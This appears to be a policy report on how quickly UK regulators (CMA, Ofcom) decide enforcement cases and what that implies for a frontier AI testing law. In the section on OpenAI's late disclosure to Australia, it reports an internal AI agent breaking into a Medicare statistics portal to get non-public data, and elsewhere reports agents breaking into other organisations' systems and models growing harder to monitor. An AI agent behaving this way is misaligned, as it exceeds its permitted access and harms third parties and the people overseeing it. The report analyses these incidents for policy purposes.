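| Gold's Gym | 17 November 2025 | Not known | 331 | Settled |
| Appliances Direct | 17 November 2025 | Not known | 331 | Settled |
| Wayfair | 17 November 2025 | Not known | 331 | Settled |
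| Viagogo | 17 November 2025 | 367 | At least 382 | Has not settled |
| **Ofcom** | | | | |
| AVS Group | Late July 2025 | Not known | About 130 | Ignored an information notice |
| Itai Tech | May 2025 | Not known | About 200 | Blocked the UK, answered late |
| 8579 LLC | Late July 2025 | Not known | About 210 | Still in breach on one site |
| Fapello | 19 November 2025 | 174 | 231 | Added age checks, then stopped answering |
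| 4chan | 10 June 2025 | Not known | 282 | Refused to cooperate |
| Suicide forum | 9 April 2025 | 324 | 399 | Denied that UK law applied, then geoblocked |
| X | 12 January 2026 | None yet | At least 326 | Changed its service |

The steps in the AA and Marks Electrical cases come from the CMA's *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) to each company. The figures for Gold's Gym, Appliances Direct and Wayfair assume that the CMA opened those cases on the same day as the others and decided them on the day it announced the fines.

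The median finished case took 275 days at the CMA and about 220 at Ofcom. Both figures are too low, because a regulator that opens easy and hard cases together closes the easy ones first, so most cases finished in a regime's early years are easy ones. Counting each open case as lasting at least as long as it has so far raises the median to 331 days for the CMA and 231 for Ofcom. These medians will not change however long the Viagogo and X cases take, because each has already lasted longer than its regulator's median.

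This doesn't mean that Ofcom is faster. Four of its seven cases in the table are about missing age checks on pornography sites. Adding one more open case, Novi's, would raise Ofcom's median to about 257 days, assuming Ofcom has not quietly closed it. The CMA's later cases are also slow. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes six that the CMA opened in March 2026, five about online reviews and one about Adobe's cancellation fees. By December, all six had lasted more than eight months, already longer than the cases against the AA, Marks Electrical and StubHub UK.

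The table may also be biased in the other direction, toward slower cases, because it leaves out investigations that ended without a fine, some of which may have been quick. Ofcom had closed more than half of its 41 investigations by October but had fined only 11 providers, so about ten or more probably ended without a fine.

The opening date is also a bit arbitrary. The CMA recorded the steps of a purchase on the AA's website on 4 September 2025, more than ten weeks before it opened the case. Ofcom first emailed Fapello's operator 209 days before opening its investigation. The fine came 440 days after that email.

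### Does settling save time?

On the figures from four cases, settling shortens the last stage of a case, from provisional to final decision, by between ten days and five weeks. The AA received its provisional decision on 6 March 2026, replied a week later, agreed to settle on 1 April and got the final decision on 15 April, after 40 days. Marks Electrical also settled, and the same stage took 47 days. Fapello's operator and the suicide forum's provider did not settle, and Ofcom took 57 days over this stage in the first case and 75 in the second.

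The gap between the AA and Viagogo is much larger than that, and nearly all of it arose before the provisional decision, which took 109 days for the AA and 367 for Viagogo. Settlement may still be part of the reason. A company that intends to admit the breach can answer questions quickly, and the CMA does not have to prepare to defend every point.

The discounts suggest that the AA and Marks Electrical began settlement talks before the CMA issued its provisional decisions. CMS's *AA receives a juggernaut sized fine from the CMA* describes 40% as the maximum for a company that settles before it receives a provisional decision. The AA got 40% even though it formally accepted the terms nearly four weeks after receiving its provisional decision. Marks Electrical's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation* reports "the maximum available" discount, although the company reached the settlement stage only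 in June, five weeks after its provisional decision. This inference depends on CMS having described the rule correctly.

Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Gold's Gym settled for the same 40% discount as the AA, but their cases took more than twice as long. So offering the discount does not reliably make a case quick.

### Is a visible breach quicker to prove?

All the cases that finished within 240 days depended on something an official could see by visiting a website: a missing age check, a fee left out of the first price, or an extra service already in the basket. The AA made the evidence in its case even clearer by changing its website on the day the investigation opened and again on 4 December, so the CMA could compare the versions page by page.

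The Wayfair and Appliances Direct cases took more work. To show that a one-day deal was false, officials have to know what happened to the price after the deadline. In the Appliances Direct case, the CMA had to show that discount codes reappeared over many days. That may explain some of the extra four months.

The investigation of X depends on evidence about risk assessment and moderation that isn't visible on any web page. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, cited the Grok case to MPs as an example of how hard it can be to establish the facts. He said of what Grok had done, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

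Gold's Gym and Viagogo do not fit this explanation well, because both cases, like the AA's, are about fees missing from a price. Gold's Gym is tiny and it settled, so neither size nor resistance explains the delay. Before the AA decision came out, Pinsent Masons already expected no update on Gold's Gym before the summer, which suggests that the CMA had planned to take longer on that case. Perhaps it put its staff on the larger cases first. The Red Driving School case also looks slow, although it concerns the same kind of fee as the AA's. The CMA's *Red Driving School* (2026) schedules evidence-gathering alone from August 2026 to January 2027, which is about as long as the whole AA case.

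A visible breach therefore makes a quick case possible, but the regulator still has to choose to hurry.

### Does it matter whether the company is in Britain?

A company's absence from the UK does not seem to delay the decision, though it makes a fine much harder to collect. Ofcom decided the Fapello case in under eight months without learning the operator's name. The CMA took about three months longer over Gold's Gym, which has premises in London. The StubHub UK case finished within ten days of the Marks Electrical case, although StubHub UK's owner is a Spanish company.

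Ofcom can even decide faster when a company does not respond. Fapello's operator did not reply to the provisional decision, so Ofcom had no arguments to answer. A large platform with a London office would send a long reply from its lawyers, which Ofcom would have to consider.

Ofcom has one advantage with the large platforms. Griffiths told the Lords committee that it already has their revenue figures, because it needed them to work out the fees the platforms pay towards its costs. It demanded revenue figures from Fapello's operator and 4chan but did not get them.

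### Do required steps, staffing or priorities cause the delay?

The company's right to reply before a final decision adds only weeks to a case. In the four finished cases where the date of the provisional decision is known, 19% to 27% of the total time fell between the provisional and final decisions. The AA took seven days to reply, and Ofcom gave Fapello's operator 29 days. The regulators spent most of the time gathering and assessing evidence before issuing a provisional decision.

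It is harder to test whether staffing explains the difference. Cheshire said Ofcom had taken on 450 people for online safety and would need more, particularly for the planned ban on social media for under-16s, which ministers expect to start in spring 2027. There is no comparable figure for the CMA's consumer team. Within a single regulator, the way staff are assigned to cases can explain why one case takes longer than another, but the total number of staff can't.

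Much of the 13 months in the suicide forum case seems to have come from Ofcom's decision to wait and watch the geoblock of July 2025. Ofcom eased off after the block and made the case a priority again only in early November. It then reached a provisional decision in about 16 weeks, almost exactly as long as the CMA needed for the AA case, even though the forum case was legally harder and the provider denied that the Act applied to it.

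Ofcom's published criteria also favour cases that are easy to prove. *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* lists what Ofcom considers when deciding how to act: the severity and scale of the harm, whether a company appears to be breaking the rules deliberately, and how strong the available evidence is. The evidence criterion favours a case against a service without age checks, even if another service reaches far more children.

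### Is Ofcom afraid of being sued?

Ofcom has said that legal risk affects how it works. It has warned that it could be "absolutely clobbered legally by deep-pocketed individuals and firms", according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He also said Ofcom would not take "stupid" risks on key cases.

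Ofcom does face legal challenges. Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* (2026) lists several appeals against Ofcom's decisions about which services should face the strictest duties, as well as court challenges to its fees and its use of powers to demand information. Wikipedia's owner, the Wikimedia Foundation, brought the first challenge under the Act and lost. By October 2026 one company was appealing against a fine.

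A company can appeal against a confirmation decision or a fine to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. Mondaq's *How Can A Regulated Provider Challenge A Decision Taken By Ofcom* (2025) explains that the tribunal applies the same principles as judicial review, so it considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully, rationally and fairly rather than deciding the case again. This protects Ofcom's judgement on the facts, but it also gives Ofcom a strong reason to be careful about procedure, because a procedural mistake could lose it a case it deserved to win. The CMA did not have this worry with the companies that settled, because they had given up the right to appeal.

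Fear of litigation could explain why Ofcom has made no final decision against a large platform. It doesn't explain as well why Ofcom fined 4chan less than seven weeks after 4chan sued it, and again in March. However, 4chan could not easily get the fines overturned in an American court, whereas X could appeal in Britain with excellent lawyers.

It is also impossible to tell whether the delay in the X case comes from the lawyers or from the difficulty of the evidence. The High Court rejected the platforms' challenges to Ofcom's information notices in October, which provides a partial test. If litigation over evidence was holding Ofcom back, its cases against large platforms should now speed up. Ofcom has several such cases, including an investigation it opened in July 2026 into how TikTok protects children from harmful content and checks users' ages.

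### The dispute over Ofcom's pace

Campaigners think Ofcom is far too slow. After Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said progress was "not happening nearly fast enough". Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died aged 14 after viewing suicide material online, called the lack of progress "staggering but sadly not surprising". He wants Ofcom to investigate the design of platforms such as TikTok and Instagram.

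Some of the people who shaped the Act agree. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records the evidence they gave to a House of Lords inquiry on 3 November. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was the responsible secretary of state when the government first proposed the law, said it "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Network, suggested that Ofcom had been reluctant to go beyond the Act's explicit requirements. She pointed out that Ofcom's codes concentrate on two of these requirements, removing illegal content and checking ages. But she said that enforcement was only just beginning, which makes the regime hard to judge.

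Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, thinks Ofcom has misread the law. He argues that the Act obliges platforms to look for illegal content before anyone complains, and says Ofcom told the Lords that the Act does not. If he is right, Ofcom could already bring cases it believes it can't. Only a court can settle the question, and that will take a long time if Ofcom avoids risky cases.

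Wright and Woods both helped design the Act's approach, so they have some reason to blame Ofcom for disappointing results. Wright acknowledged his bias, but he still defends a law based on broad duties because, he says, a list of dos and don'ts would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

Smith thinks this flexibility is part of the problem, because when Parliament gives a regulator broad discretion, it also has to add safeguards such as consultation, which take time. He quotes the Children's Commissioner for England, who complained that Ofcom's code on protecting children read like a technical document for companies. Smith replies that a code is meant to be such a document, since the Act requires it to be clear and detailed enough for companies to know what to do. He predicts that Parliament will keep alternating between flexible laws and prescriptive ones.

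Other critics want less regulation, or at least a different kind, and faster enforcement of the present rules would not satisfy them. Smith mentions a 41-point report in which the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group propose changes to the Act that put users' rights first.

Ofcom defends the time it takes by saying that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear companies out. This is a convincing explanation for the years it spent writing codes. Cheshire made the same point when he said that until there is a code, there is nothing to measure a company against. It explains less well how long individual cases take, because Ofcom consults on its policies, not on whether to fine a particular company, and hearing companies out has taken weeks. Of Ofcom's reasons, the need for robust evidence best fits the table.

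The critics' best example is the suicide forum, where Ofcom relied on a geoblock that did not work properly and let an exceptionally serious case lose priority. Their argument is weaker for pornography sites, because Ofcom fined AVS within about four months and decided the other pornography cases in the table within eight.

#### The Lords inquiry and Ofcom's reviews

The Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry on 27 July 2026, a week after Ofcom announced that it had run out of options against the forum. The committee referred to evidence that the Act is "not working as well as it should" (Figueiredo, *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny*, 2026) and asked for views on 14 questions (Lewis Silkin, *House of Lords Committee seeks views on Online Safety Act*, 2026).

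The committee has not announced any conclusions. UK Parliament's *The Online Safety Act* shows that the committee had published only evidence and letters by 16 November.

Cheshire told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom was also "literally just finishing" a review of its own online safety structures, measures and resources, and that he wanted to discuss it with the secretary of state first. In written evidence, Ofcom promised to look for ways to work faster. Its separate review of enforcement powers with the government has so far produced the ideas that Griffiths sent to the Lords, but ministers have not published a decision on which they will accept. According to Mondaq's article on legal challenges, Ofcom is also considering how to use its powers against senior managers.

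### Which causes can these cases separate?

The table is enough to reject two explanations for the delays. The right to reply takes up too little of the total time to be the main cause, and cases against foreign companies without a UK presence did not take longer to reach a decision than cases against British ones.

The table can't isolate the effect of settlement, because all the settled cases in it are the CMA's. It also can't show whether X's case is slow because the rules require judgement, because X is large or because X is willing to sue. A final decision on Viagogo would help with the first problem, since the breach is simple but the company has not settled. The Instagram case may help with the second, since Meta is as large and as willing to sue as X, but the main evidence is a pair of risk assessments that it should have completed before a known launch date. If Ofcom decides that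 case much faster than X's, the difficulty of the evidence probably matters more than the company's size or willingness to sue.

The lack of a deadline may also have slowed some cases. The CMA met its nine-month limit for designating Google and Apple, even though those cases were far more complicated than the AA's, but the rules that followed slipped by months. This suggests that a statutory deadline can make a regulator finish even a difficult investigation on time, though two cases can't prove it.

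One inference is that Parliament could set a similar limit for decisions under a frontier AI testing law, but a deadline has drawbacks. A regulator could meet it by doing more work before formally opening a case, as the CMA did with the AA, or by dropping the allegations that are hardest to prove. A developer might also answer slowly to let the time run out, so the law would need to pause the deadline while the regulator waited for information.

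## Would frontier AI developers respond as the companies in these cases did?

Frontier AI developers would probably treat a UK testing law much as the large platforms have treated Ofcom. They would answer most questions, negotiate over the details and go to court when a demand threatened something valuable. This is an inference, as are the other predictions below about how they would act.

The table compares them with the three main groups of companies that Ofcom and the CMA have dealt with.

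| | Absent foreign sites | Companies that settled with the CMA | Large platforms | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices and assets in the UK | Usually none that Ofcom could find | Usually | Usually | Offices in most cases |
| UK customers | Many visitors, but often little income to lose | Worth keeping, and often the whole business | Millions of users | Consumers, businesses and public bodies |
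| Reputation | Some owners are anonymous | Known brands | Known worldwide | Known worldwide, and some promote their safety work |
| Dealings with the regulator | Often silent or hostile | Admitted the breach | Negotiate, and sometimes sue | Let UK AISI test models by agreement |
| Ability to leave | Easy, with a geoblock | Hard for British companies | Technically easy but expensive | Easy for one model, expensive for the whole business |

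Frontier AI developers most resemble the large platforms, and some of them are the same companies. Google and Meta both run large platforms and develop AI, and Elon Musk controls both X and SpaceXAI. Neither regulator has yet fined any of these platforms under the new laws, so nobody knows how they would react to a large fine. There is more evidence of how they react to demands for information, because Meta and X were among the companies that challenged Ofcom's notices in the High Court and lost.

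### What do the developers have in Britain?

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI chose London in 2023 for its first office outside the United States, and Anthropic and Meta have offices there too. SpaceXAI's ties to the UK are less clear. Its best-known connection is through X, but the company Ofcom is investigating over X is Irish.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in 2025, on subjects such as public services and AI security. The memoranda do not require the companies to hand over models, but a developer that defied a testing law would risk its chances of government work.

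Even if a developer has a UK office, bailiffs might not be able to collect a fine of hundreds of millions of pounds. The British subsidiary might own few assets, while its American parent owns the model and receives the customers' payments. The law would need to let the regulator pursue other companies in the same group, as the OSA sometimes does. Google and Meta would be easier to collect from than a younger AI company, because they also have large advertising businesses in the UK.

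The same offices also give developers some influence over ministers. A government that wants growth, as this one does, will not want a leading AI company to move its researchers abroad. So although a strong British presence makes fines easier to collect, it may also make ministers less keen on a law that allows them.

### Have the developers asked for rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly supported binding rules. On 6 October 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would support tighter safety regulation, such as mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

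Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have gone further. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that he proposed several legislative measures around the start of December. A short second-hand account, Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026), lists compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after training for safety checks. It also says that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model itself.

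These statements would make it embarrassing for either company to refuse a test outright, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a particular demand. Kwon made his offer while apologising for a security breach. A company can also sincerely support an industry-wide rule and still argue that a regulator has asked it for too much.

Developers' voluntary cooperation has also varied. Sharecast News (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI was "proactively offering" the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were less advanced after four or five meetings. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP). In June it agreed to share Mythos after months of EU requests, The Next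 Web reports.

By then the Commission had warned that it would get access if necessary once its enforcement powers began in August. That warning may have persuaded Anthropic, though the company may also have needed time to arrange access safely. Either way, Anthropic supports regulation in general but kept a public authority waiting for months when the law didn't require it to act sooner.

### How did developers answer the EU's demands?

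The best evidence on compulsory demands comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and have outside experts test their models. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office has since sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August.

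The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external testing and monitoring after release. It sent other questions to more than 30 AI companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks about compliance. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified two of them in October.

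The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Although that makes them sound optional, a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover for ignoring such a request, according to Mondaq's account. For some other AI systems, a company may ignore one.

All the companies answered, according to an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. In this they differed clearly from 4chan and the operator of Fapello. The quality of the answers is harder to judge. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and that the AI Office had found the documents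 insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, how they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked full information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If she is right, even an honest developer could give a regulator incomplete answers.

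On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. The Commission had not yet announced any investigations or fines.

So the EU's experience suggests that developers will answer a regulator's letters. It hardly tests whether they would hand over an unreleased model, which would be a much greater burden than filling in a questionnaire. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers argued that the law's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

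The UK would also have less bargaining power than the EU, which is a much larger market. After ChatGPT passed 45 million monthly users in the EU, OpenAI said it was preparing to meet extra duties that apply from the end of December, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). It might not do as much for the UK market alone.

### What does OpenAI's late disclosure to Australia show?

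OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is a better test of candour, because the authorities did not know about it until the company told them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using documents that a minister released to parliament.

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

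OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare at an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The delay before the email therefore had two parts:

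$$54 \text{ days to record the breach} + 29 \text{ days to report it} = 83 \text{ days}$$

A legal duty to report incidents immediately would mainly have shortened the 29 days. Shortening the 54 days would have required a law that made OpenAI monitor its agents more closely while they were running. The law should also give developers a dedicated address for reports, since OpenAI's warning went unread in a general inbox. The CMA had a similar problem contacting a company when Euro Car Parks mistook the regulator's emails for a scam.

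Kwon apologised at the October hearing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that it had been waiting until it knew more. OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately.

European law already required developers to report serious incidents when OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about separate cases of unauthorised activity by their models, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). It is unclear whether the legal duty prompted them to report, because the incidents had already attracted wide publicity and the companies had little to gain by keeping quiet.

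One late email about one breach is also weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a compulsory demand, because Australia had not made such a demand. But it shows that a developer on good terms with a government may still take a month to share bad news.

### Could a developer dispute the law or ask Washington for help?

A developer could argue that British law does not cover training and testing done abroad. A similar dispute over scope is already under way in the EU. Constantin reports that lawyers read the AI Act's research exemption as covering model testing. If they are right, the Act may not cover the incidents that most worry the Commission, because those incidents occurred during tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

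Parliament could avoid much of this argument by stating that the testing duty covers unreleased models and models used only internally. British judges would then have to apply the duty to those models. A developer without UK assets might still resist collection of a fine in an American court, as 4chan could.

Support from the US government might be more effective. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July, The Next Web reports. The Commission still sent its AI requests a month later, but questions are much less provocative than fines. Britain is smaller than the EU and might find a tariff threat harder to resist.

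The US government could also forbid a developer to give a British body access to a model, as it has done once before. The developer could not then obey both countries, and a fine would only punish it for following American law. A British statute would need an exception for that situation, though developers would have an incentive to use it as an excuse.

American politics may be becoming less favourable to the companies. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. But Trump is still president, and a new Congress cannot easily stop him from privately pressing a foreign government.

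### Would withdrawing a model protect people in Britain?

A geoblock on a pornography site achieves much of what the OSA is for, but if a developer withheld an AI model from British customers, most of the danger could remain. A criminal abroad could use the model to attack a British hospital, or the developer could lose control of it during training.

The Medicare breach is a real example of the second danger. The model had not been released, so it could not have had any Australian customers, but it broke into an Australian government system.

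Withdrawal could therefore leave Britain worse off. People there would lose the benefits of the model, and UK AISI might lose its chance to examine it, but much of the risk would remain. A court order blocking the developer's products in the UK would have the same weakness.

Withholding one model is much easier than leaving the country. SpaceXAI already restricts some of Grok's features for people with UK internet addresses. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Such decisions can be temporary, as Pornhub's partial return to the UK showed.

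Whether a developer would leave altogether depends partly on how far the law reaches. Suppose that Britain provides a share $s$ of its profit. A UK law holds back its newest model everywhere in the world for a share $f$ of each year, and the developer loses a share $g$ of its profit during those periods. If it cares only about profit, it does better to leave Britain when:

$$s < f \times g$$

For example, if a developer releases three models a year and each has to wait a month, $f$ is 25%. If it makes a fifth less profit during those months, $f \times g$ is 5%, and it would gain by leaving if it made less than 5% of its profit in Britain. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a fairly short worldwide delay could cost a developer more than the British market is worth.

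If the law delayed only the British release, the developer would lose $s \times f \times g$ by staying. That is always less than $s$, so on this measure it would always lose more by leaving. But everyone outside Britain could use the model before the tests were complete, including anyone who wanted to use it against British targets. Parliament would have to choose between this narrow rule, which gives developers little reason to leave, and a broader one that offers more protection but might drive some of them out.

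The sum leaves out offices and staff. Google DeepMind would find it much harder to leave the UK than a developer with only a sales team in London. Lawmakers could use that by writing a law that applies to any company that develops frontier models in the UK, whether or not it sells them there.

### Models that anyone can download

Openly downloadable models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can copy the model and run it without the developer's help. Ofcom struggled with a single mirror site of the suicide forum, whereas everyone who downloads an open model has a complete copy to share. The licence for Meta's 2024 image-reading models gave people in the EU no right to use them, but it couldn't prevent anyone from copying the files.

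Test results could prevent such a model's release only if a regulator ran the tests before publication. Once the weights are public, UK AISI can download them and run any test without permission, but a fine or an order cannot undo the release. Tests after release would still be useful as a warning, for instance to banks that needed to fix a weakness the model could exploit.

Meta has a large business in Britain, so a regulator could at least punish it for publishing an untested model. The regulator would have much less power over a developer with no British staff, assets or paying customers. Such a developer would resemble the foreign websites with no presence in Britain, except that its product could do far more damage.

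The EU's AI Act does not exempt open models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received requests for information. Virkkunen said all the companies had replied, which may include the Chinese ones. But the Commission has not published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer without a European presence has cooperated.

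Parliament could instead put duties on the cloud companies that host open models for British customers. Many of these companies have UK assets, and they could refuse to offer untested models. That would keep such models out of most ordinary businesses, but it would not stop someone who had already downloaded a copy from using it.

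## Would enforcement come soon enough, and cost enough, to affect an AI model's release?

If a developer refused to let a British regulator test a new model, any fine would almost certainly come after the model's release. It might still influence the next release, but probably only if it was much larger than any fine Ofcom or the CMA has imposed so far. Both predictions are inferred from cases about websites and driving lessons rather than AI testing.

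### How quickly do new models appear?

The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index, which combines several measures of a language model's performance into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in September, so the lead has changed again since June.

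The seven-week figure covers the whole industry, but a regulator would be dealing with one company. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks later, at the start of September. It also sells other models, so 12 weeks is a cautious estimate of the time between one developer's releases.

### A hypothetical refusal

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks and refuses to let the regulator test it first. The regulator opens a case and sends a formal notice the same day, but has no power to delay the release. The developer releases the model on day 14 and a successor every 12 weeks after that.

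| Step | At the speed of the AA case | At the speed of the X case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator opens the case and sends a notice | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer releases the untested model | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Provisional decision | Day 109 | Day 326 at the earliest |
| Developer replies | Day 116 | Day 333 at the earliest |
| Final decision | Day 149 | Day 366 at the earliest |
| Successors released by then | 1 | 4 |
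| Changes of leader across the industry by then | 3 | 7 |

The X column is partly a guess, because Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by 4 December. It is based on the unlikely assumptions that X would reply as quickly as the AA did and that Ofcom would then finish as quickly as the CMA did.

The AA column also gives an optimistic timeline. DLA Piper's *The AA agrees a fine in the first CMA consumer protection enforcement* (2026) warns against reading much into the timing of one settled case, and notes that the CMA has a general duty to move quickly but no fixed deadline. Macfarlanes expect cases to take longer when the company does not settle or the breach is harder to classify.

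A refusal would be easier to prove than most breaches, but the CMA still took 97 days after the deadline to fine Euro Car Parks for not answering.

Ofcom took much longer over a similar case against Meta, which also develops AI. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026), Meta gave inaccurate answers to five questions about its WhatsApp business messaging service. Ofcom brought the case under the Communications Act 2003, which is older than the OSA. It opened the investigation on 23 January 2026 and fined Meta £450,000 on 9 November. The case took 290 days even though Meta admitted the breaches and settled. At that speed, the developer in the example would have released three successors before the final decision.

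#### What if the developer cooperates late?

Late cooperation can also delay a case. On 1 April 2025, Ofcom asked the file-sharing service Im.ge for its record of the risks of illegal content and gave it a month to reply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced investigation into the provider of Im.ge*. Im.ge sent nothing. Ofcom issued a provisional decision on the missing assessment on 11 February 2026, and Im.ge produced one only after that, dated 3 March.

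Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge* explains that Ofcom treated this as a material change, withdrew its provisional decision and issued a revised one on 29 July. Ofcom was then back at the provisional stage, nearly 16 months after it first asked for the document. A developer could cause a similar delay by handing over its model the day after a provisional decision, and by then the model could have been on sale for months.

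#### Does the delay matter?

The delay matters more if other people can copy what the model does. Epoch AI found that openly downloadable models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. A decision that took as long as the AA case would come before downloadable models caught up with the untested model, but one that took as long as the X case would come after. By then, restricting the original model would do much less to keep those capabilities from criminals.

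A quick release does not always cause harm soon afterwards. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Fable 5's launch. A poll like this could easily miss a rare but serious attack, such as one on a hospital.

### How large could a fine be?

Anthropic is a convenient example because it has had to publish its accounts as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* extends the figures to the end of September.

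Both of these are booked revenue, which a company has already recorded in its accounts. AI companies often quote a run rate instead, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. This assumes sales will continue at the same pace, so for a fast-growing company the run rate is far higher than the last year's revenue. Anthropic's original filing has a place for its run rate but leaves the number blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The last row of this table is therefore calculated from the third quarter.

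| Basis | Revenue | 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Booked, full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | $459 million |
| Booked, nine months to 30 September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Run rate, third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | About $68 billion | About $6.8 billion |

Under the rules that the CMA applied to the AA, the maximum fine depends on the company's figures for the last accounting period that ended before the final decision, or for the period before that if those figures are not ready. A testing law with the same rule would limit a fine on Anthropic in December 2026 to about $459 million. Once the 2026 accounts were available, the limit would be at least $3.3 billion. So a slow case against a fast-growing developer could end with a much higher maximum fine.

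#### Why the maximum is a poor guide

The AA's fine shows how far a regulator may stop below its maximum. The CMA started with 15% of the group's UK turnover of £1.45 billion and took off 5% because the AA had cooperated:

$$0.15 \times £1.45\text{ billion} \times 0.95 \approx £206.6\text{ million}$$

The CMA then decided that this would be disproportionate and cut it by about 97%, to £7 million. The settlement discount reduced the fine to £4.2 million. Even before that discount, the fine was about 5% of the roughly £145 million the CMA could have imposed. Macfarlanes think this judgement about proportionality will often determine the size of a fine, so the earlier calculations would have little practical effect.

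The CMA was much stricter with Euro Car Parks, fining it 75% of the maximum for not answering. The two maximums differ, but the contrast shows that a regulator can use most of its fining power when it wants to.

Before the discount, the AA's fine was 0.48% of its turnover. The same share of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $160 million, which is less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter and about 3% of a month's revenue. If skipping a test let a developer release a model a month earlier, and this raised that month's revenue by more than 3%, the extra revenue would exceed the fine. A $3.3 billion fine would be about 60% of a month's revenue, so a developer would be very unlikely to gain from skipping the test.

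The CMA might not cut an AI developer's fine as heavily as it cut the AA's. It reduced the AA's fine partly because driving lessons were a small part of the business and the company was refunding the fees. A leading model is a large part of an AI developer's business, and a developer that missed a test would have no obvious refund to offer.

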